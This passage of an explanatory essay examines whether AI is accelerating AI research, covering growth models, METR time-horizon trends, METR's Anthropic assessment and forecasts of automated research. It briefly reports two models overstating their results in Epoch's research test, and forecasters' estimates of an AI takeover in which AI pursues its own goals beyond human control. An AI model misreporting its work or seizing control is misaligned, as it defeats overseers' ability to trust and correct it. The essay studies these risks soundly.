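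His reply rebuts the claim that retraining prevents acceleration. It is a much weaker argument for a singularity, which would require training times to keep halving forever. Forethought estimates that software could become about 10^13 times as efficient, or double in efficiency about 43 times, before it reaches physical limits. If training time halves once every six doublings, a run that starts at 100 days would still take about 16 hours at those limits.

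### What gradual automation changes

Even with short delays, research will probably shift from humans to machines gradually, because companies will automate some tasks years before others. Forethought expects the shift to be slower where tasks are more varied, take longer, or require collecting data from the physical world. Software research is the easiest of the three loops to automate on all these counts, and chip production is the hardest.

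Forethought estimates that the handover could take anywhere from months to decades, and that progress could be 2 to 100 times as fast by the end. For software alone, it cites speculative estimates of 2 to 20 times. For chip technology, it cites interviews with experts who thought an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as people might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the next year. The chip production loop would probably get the smallest initial boost, since factories take years to build.

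Spreading out the change makes it much gentler. If progress becomes ten times as fast over ten years, its growth rate rises by about 26% a year, compared with 47% a month if the change takes six months. Gradual automation also gives companies time to shorten their training runs, so retraining is a smaller obstacle later and the explosion can be faster once automation is complete.

The loops may also stop being gradual. If the software loop produced much more capable AI in a short time, that AI could quickly take over chip research and shorten some of its delays. But a loop needs both short cycles and large gains per cycle to cause a sudden change, and it is uncertain whether software research has both.

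### A phase transition without a singularity

Ord thinks that a floor on the generation time is likely, and he describes how an intelligence explosion might then unfold:

1. People do the research, and the technology grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of the work, generation times fall, and growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. If each cycle still multiplies the level by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
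4. The technology approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off like the top of an S-curve.

For example, suppose that each cycle doubles a technology's level, the first takes 12 months, each later one is 10% shorter, and no cycle can take less than a month. Growth is super-exponential for 24 cycles, or a little over nine years, and then exponential, with a doubling every month. The level doubles once in the first year overall and 12 times in the tenth.

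This is a phase transition as defined here. At first, the doubling time depends on how fast people can do research. By the third phase, it depends on the shortest cycle machines can complete, and the old trend is no longer useful for predicting progress. There is no singularity, because the cycles stop getting shorter.

The transition can still be abrupt. If each cycle took half as long as the one before, rather than 10% less, growth would go from one doubling a year to one a month in under two years. A steady pace afterward would not make the transition harmless. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace.

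The length of the third phase depends on how much room for improvement is left. Using the software figures above, if training can never take less than a week, training time reaches that minimum after about 23 doublings, which leaves about 20 doublings of exponential growth before the physical limits. Ord warns that progress could also stop far below those limits. For instance, neural networks may be much worse than the best possible algorithms, or there may be no training data for some skills. If the actual limit is low enough, growth could level off before the third phase begins.

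A forecaster in the middle of the second phase could not tell from the growth curve that the phase would end. In the example where each cycle is 10% shorter than the last, growth would reach a singularity at exactly ten years if the cycles could keep shrinking. With a one-month minimum cycle length, the curve is identical until ten months before that date. Someone who knew how long the fastest possible training run takes could have predicted the difference years earlier.

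## Reading the AI record for a change of regime

If AI research is moving from human speed towards machine speed, AI capabilities should start to rise faster than their old trend. By December 2026, several measures were rising faster. But a steeper line can also come from the choice of scale, a new training method that gives a one-time gain, or one company catching up with another. A forecaster has to consider these explanations before concluding that the rule of growth has changed.

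### Choosing a scale

The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with Ord's chess programs. If a program gains 50 Elo points every year, its odds of winning rise by about a third each year.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale can settle which description of AI is right. Anyone who claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, needs a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of capability, just as each degree on a thermometer always represents the same difference in temperature. Benchmarks don't provide one. Their scores can usually rank two models, but a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in capability or hardly any. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for instance, the first success would matter far more than a later rise in the success rate.

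This is a serious objection to estimating a growth exponent from a benchmark, because stretching the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. It is a weaker objection to identifying a sharp bend on a particular date. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 100, then by 20 points a year. Squaring every score turns both lines into curves, but the squared score still climbs twice as fast just after the bend as just before it. No smooth change of scale can remove the bend or alter that ratio. The ratio is less reliable when the slopes are measured further from the bend, because they then come from different parts of the scale.

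Scores with a maximum can seem to jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Steady improvement could produce a rise like this. Suppose a model starts at 1% and its odds of success grow 2.7-fold every month. Its score is 3% after one month, 17% after three, 80% after six and 99% after nine. About two-thirds of the rise falls between months three and six, although the odds grow at a constant rate. The score also depends on the setup, as GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

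METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has no maximum, and its unit is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the task takes people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

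A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A hyperbola fitted to time horizons would reach infinity on some date. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one type of task, however long, rather than infinite intelligence, and the model could still be poor at other types. Suppose a model makes ten fatal mistakes, at random moments, in every 100 hours' worth of work. Its time horizon is 6.9 hours. If its developers eliminate two of the ten mistakes each year, the time horizon rises to 8.7 hours, then 11.6, 17.3 and 34.7, and becomes infinite in the fifth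 year. The doubling time keeps shrinking even though the error rate falls by the same amount each year.

### Whether time horizons are still speeding up

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

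Progress has clearly outpaced the old trend, under which the time horizon would have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. Public models reached up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. The estimates made in between do not support the conclusion that doubling times are still shrinking, though a forecaster who sees only the two headline figures might draw it.

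| Source | Period | Doubling time, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Long run | 210 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 so far | 135 |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2024 | 109 |
| METR, January 2026 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 |
| METR, January 2026 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 |
| METR, November 2026 tasks | Latest trend | About 110 |

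The first three figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), and the next four from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's November figure is longer than the 89 days it had calculated in January and almost the same as the 109 days from its original tasks, whereas on a hyperbola the newest doubling time should be the shortest. A single change of pace in 2024 or 2025 could explain most of the table. A period that starts before the change mixes slow growth with fast growth, so periods that start later give shorter doubling times.

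The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, but it attributes the faster trend to higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for older models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the one for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The revised January set included 31 tasks that METR thought would take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them.

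*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower.

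METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The later data are too short and noisy for a firm answer. Going from one hour to 27 takes fewer than five doublings, and if the growth exponent were 1.1, the fifth doubling would take only about a quarter less time than the first. For a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 320 minutes with a range of 170 to 729, which is about one doubling in each direction.

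One plausible cause of a single change of pace is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If a company raises the share of its training budget spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, that share doubles more than five times, but it can then double only once more. Progress could be unusually fast while the share rises and slow down afterwards.

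The gains also depend on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. AI research includes choosing what to study as well as writing code, so a software time horizon probably still overstates how much of it AI can take over.

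### One frontier made of several companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November described the result as above the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days.

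*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that a straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Steady exponential progress should therefore add the same number of points each year, and faster-than-exponential progress should add a growing number.

The index has bent upwards at least once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote after METR's November report on Anthropic that the slope had roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason step by step, and was roughly constant before and after that. The bend came from OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, at different times, so the second bend could be the same training advance reaching Anthropic a year later. If AI were repeatedly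 speeding up research across the industry, the frontier might now be moving at four times its original pace.

A frontier that combines several companies' scores can also appear to accelerate when no single company's progress does. If each company's best score follows its own straight line, the frontier follows the leader's line and becomes steeper whenever a company with a steeper line takes the lead.

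The growth rate of a total can also rise while the growth rates of its parts stay constant. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Suppose the slower company starts with ten times the revenue of the faster one and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the faster one grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

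A high index score may also exaggerate how useful a model is for research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

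Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

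METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

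Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models rule out a single jump as the explanation for the rise, because they continue to rise along a steeper line. With public models alone, a forecaster could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, was only about one point above that line.

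The commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a bend. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, raised the ratio to 1.69. A jump therefore explains part of the speed-up but probably not all of it. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large, and that index scores may tend to form straight lines because companies design new benchmarks in response to new models.

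METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, which is consistent with a late gain from reasoning training. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted also mentioned hiring, and one favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic blacked out.

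Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and list much of what was missing, but it noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

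### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was also plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the public statement gave readers a poor idea of how close the speed-up was to 2.

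According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

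Anthropic also tests how well its models can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for research, in which case a general index would miss some of the improvement that matters most for the feedback loop. But Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, so a single rise on this test isn't much evidence of a trend.

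### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

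Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements may both be true. If Kavukcuoglu used the phrase in its broad sense, AI could be helping a great deal but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Progress would then stay steady instead of slowing. The October report deserves more weight as evidence about pace because, unlike the later remark, it includes a measured trend.

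DeepMind's experience also shows that a laboratory can have AI write most of its code without progressing much faster. This fits METR's lower estimate for all developers combined, and the view that Anthropic sped up partly because it was catching up. It could also mean that Anthropic uses AI more effectively and that DeepMind will speed up later.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could supply research ideas as well as code. It gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak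 evidence that they could have invented it.

One method is a small sample, and models have improved since, but the result fits METR's finding that models are weakest where the work needs judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally studied those questions rejected both results. AI can therefore speed up research considerably before it can run the research loop alone.

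### How much feedback a doubled pace implies

Suppose that Anthropic really is progressing twice as fast and that AI is the whole cause. This would still not show that the reproduction number, R, is above 1. Let the pace without feedback be 1, which the company maintains by hiring people and buying chips fast enough to offset rising difficulty. Each unit of improvement then leads to R further units in the next cycle, so

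pace in the next cycle = 1 + R × pace in this cycle

The table starts with a pace of 1 and switches on three strengths of feedback.

| Cycle | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 | R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| Long run | 2 | 10 | No limit |

A pace of about 2 appears in every column, so it could be the permanent effect of a loop far below the threshold or the first step of one that has crossed it. When R is below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − R). If METR's estimate of 1.9 is a settled pace, R is 0.47, and even the top of METR's range, 2.9, gives an R of only 0.66. If only one cycle has passed, 1.9 gives an R of 0.9.

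A loop below the threshold can also transform a company's progress. With R at 0.9, progress becomes ten times as fast but still depends on outside inputs. If the company stopped adding people and chips fast enough to offset rising difficulty, the extra progress would fade, whereas with R above 1 it would continue to grow.

Cotra's estimate of how much AI must be helping researchers raises a further difficulty. Because overall progress depends on training compute as well as better methods, she calculates that AI would have to make the discovery of methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If experiments matter as much as researchers' labour, AI would have to speed up labour by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She suggests that the help may now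 be about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Those figures are much higher than the 2.5-fold increase in output per researcher that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code in July. On Cotra's assumptions, a 2.5-fold increase would speed up overall progress by only about 30% to 40%. AI's help may have grown very quickly after the second quarter, code output may be a poor measure of that help, or something other than AI may have caused more of the doubling than METR believes. The people reporting a twelvefold gain may also have misjudged how long their work would have taken without AI.

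Repeated measurements could distinguish between the columns of the table. In this simple model, each rise in pace is R times the rise before it, so three readings one cycle apart are enough:

R = (third reading − second reading) / (second reading − first reading)

Readings of 1, 1.9 and 2.7 give an R of 0.89. If the last reading were 3.0, R would be 1.22. An error of about 10% in one reading can move the estimate across the threshold, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far wider than that. The calculation also works only if outside inputs keep growing at their old rate and equal gains mean the same thing at every level of the scale. Lewis says AI benchmarks lack the second property.

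An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed and the models were randomly assigned, hiring and bigger budgets can't explain the difference.

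The pilot covers one engineering task with an automatic score, so it shows little about finding new ideas. It measures only how much a better model helps researchers, but R also depends on how much harder the next improvement has become. To estimate R, METR would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, on several kinds of research. Anthropic or another laboratory would have to record the labor hours and computing power that each further gain required. If the speed-up from each generation consistently outgrew the extra effort needed to build the next, that would be evidence that the loop was above its threshold.

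## Turning the estimates into a forecast

Anthropic's doubled pace could come from either a feedback loop far below its threshold or one that has just crossed it, so a forecast has to give probabilities. To make the forecast, a forecaster defines an event, estimates the probability of each thing it depends on, and combines the results.

### Defining the event

People who compare AI "timelines" are often talking about different events. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists six, including when AI takes over AI research, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. Two forecasters who both answer "2029" may disagree by years about any one of these.

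A usable definition names a quantity, an amount, a period and a deadline. For a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean averaging at least three years of progress at the old pace per year. Effective compute reflects both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If a new model is trained with twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled.

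This definition still requires judgement, because no single benchmark can compare models that far apart. METR imagined a panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value.

The event also depends only on the speed of progress, so a pace that tripled once and then stayed constant would count. Forecasting a feedback loop past its threshold needs a further question about how the pace changes, such as whether it will still be rising a year later without faster growth in staff or chips.

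### A worked example

A simpler event to forecast is that, before the end of 2030, AI software makes as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in three years. If software efficiency used to double every nine months, which is close to Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5-fold a year, this means four doublings in a year.

Suppose full automation of the research initially cuts the doubling time to four months, and λ, the exponent for crowding, is 0.6. With a returns ratio of 0.75, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the first four take 20 months and the event never happens. With a ratio of 1.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The first four take just over 13 months, but the second through fifth take 11.5 months, so the event happens about 15 months after automation.

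The event then has four requirements. The probabilities below are only illustrations, and the last column shows how the forecast changes when one probability varies across its range.

| Requirement | Probability | Range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation by September 2029 | 60% | 30–90% | 9–28% |
| Returns ratio of 1.5 rather than 0.75 | 50% | 20–80% | 8–30% |
| Room for at least five more doublings | 90% | 80–99% | 17–21% |
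| Shortest time per doubling of one month rather than four | 70% | 40–95% | 11–26% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives a forecast of 19%. A fuller version would replace each one with a distribution, draw thousands of random combinations and count how often the event happens.

The returns ratio affects the forecast most in this table, but the starting pace, which the table holds fixed, matters more. If automation cuts the doubling time to two months instead of four, the first four doublings take only ten months even with a ratio of 0.75. The event then no longer depends on the ratio, and the forecast doubles to 38%. If it cuts the doubling time only to eight months, the event takes nearly four years even with a ratio of 1.5. Full automation would then have to arrive by early 2027 for the event to happen in time, and the forecast falls close to zero.

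Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the requirements are independent. But if improvements are easy to find, the returns ratio will be higher and automation will probably come sooner. Suppose the chance of automation in time is 80% when the ratio is 1.5 and 40% when it is 0.75. The average chance is still 60%, but the forecast rises from 19% to 25%.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

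In 2025 Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all AI research. They drew three inputs at random from wide ranges:

- Software progress at first becomes 2 to 32 times as fast.
- The returns ratio is between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, before it reaches its limits.

They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measured past progress from all sources, so software improvements also had to match the gains that had come from more computing power.

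These probabilities assume that full automation has already happened. If there is a 60% chance that it comes in time, the 60% chance after automation becomes 36% overall. In the worked example, the chance after automation is only 32%, largely because progress starts at 2.25 times the old pace, whereas the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, on a logarithmic scale, is eight times.

Their estimate of the limits is the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson interviewed people about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. He calls the result especially speculative and accepts that a much wider range would be reasonable. A wider range would raise the forecast probability of very large explosions.

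### What forecasters expected in METR's pilot

METR ran its survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and published it in August 2025. Eight participants had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions. The experts gave a median probability of 20% for a threefold acceleration, and the superforecasters gave 8%.

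The two groups nearly agreed when METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Neither group thought superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would change its forecast much, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

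The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, a median probability of over 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap did not close even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but the superforecasters were split.

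The medians are fragile because the survey had only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also predates the evidence from 2026. But in a later, broader survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the groups again mostly agreed about how much progress to expect, and where they differed, experts expected more.

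### How the AI Futures Model treats shrinking doubling times

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could do all of a leading company's coding. The group's later AI Futures Model also used time horizons, to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

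In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether doubling times will keep shrinking.

These two problems make each other worse. Suppose the time horizon is 27 hours and its next doubling takes 110 days. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, steady exponential growth gets there in 22 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, growth gets there in 17 months, only five months sooner. But if an Automated Coder needs an infinite horizon, steady exponential growth never gets there, while growth with shrinking doubling times gets there in three years.

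Choosing a finite target is also a judgement. In April, Kokotajlo (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) cut his target from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

In August the group therefore added other methods. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or until May 2028. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 instead, the date is less than four months later, so uncertainty about the target matters much less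 than it does with time horizons. The method's weak point is the estimate of current uplift, which relies partly on self-reports from Anthropic's employees.

The August version also simulates the training runs that a company needs before it can use better methods. Lifland and colleagues say this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The table shows how two of the forecasters moved their median dates for an Automated Coder.

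| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. In August, Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on dates after April 2030, while Lifland put the same chance on dates after October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, every member of the team thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would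 beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if the assessment was right, Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then tried several ways of extending the new data.

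| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

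The last method deserves less trust than its precise date suggests. When a model assigns a probability below 4% to something that then happens, the model may be wrong, and keeping only the few simulations that match what happened leaves its other assumptions in place. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The forecast also moved later when they required the simulations to have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well, so one more data point could shift it again.

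Their own forecasting record is a reason for some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Yet by the November calculation, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The discrepancy could arise because benchmarks and revenue lag while research speeds up, but it could also mean that the 1.7 figure is too high.

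### Who else shortened their forecasts

Paul Christiano, who had favoured continuous acceleration in the debate about economic history, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that week by predicting "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as unable to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

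Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but spoke as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month and to METR's finding about Anthropic.

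The mathematical results are weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can check a proof but not a choice of experiments.

Mowshowitz thinks these forecasters revised their forecasts in the right direction, but that some overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting.

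### The case for longer forecasts

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the assessment covers only the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines often accept that this automation may come soon. They doubt that it would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, because that may require data from outside AI research. None of the measurements made inside Anthropic address whether automated AI research could make that leap quickly.

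He also proposes that researchers may have had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic's experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. That would explain a substantial part of a 1.9-fold speed-up, but leave a factor of about 1.5 unexplained. It would also affect the forecast, because a company can't keep raising its spending on experiments faster and faster.

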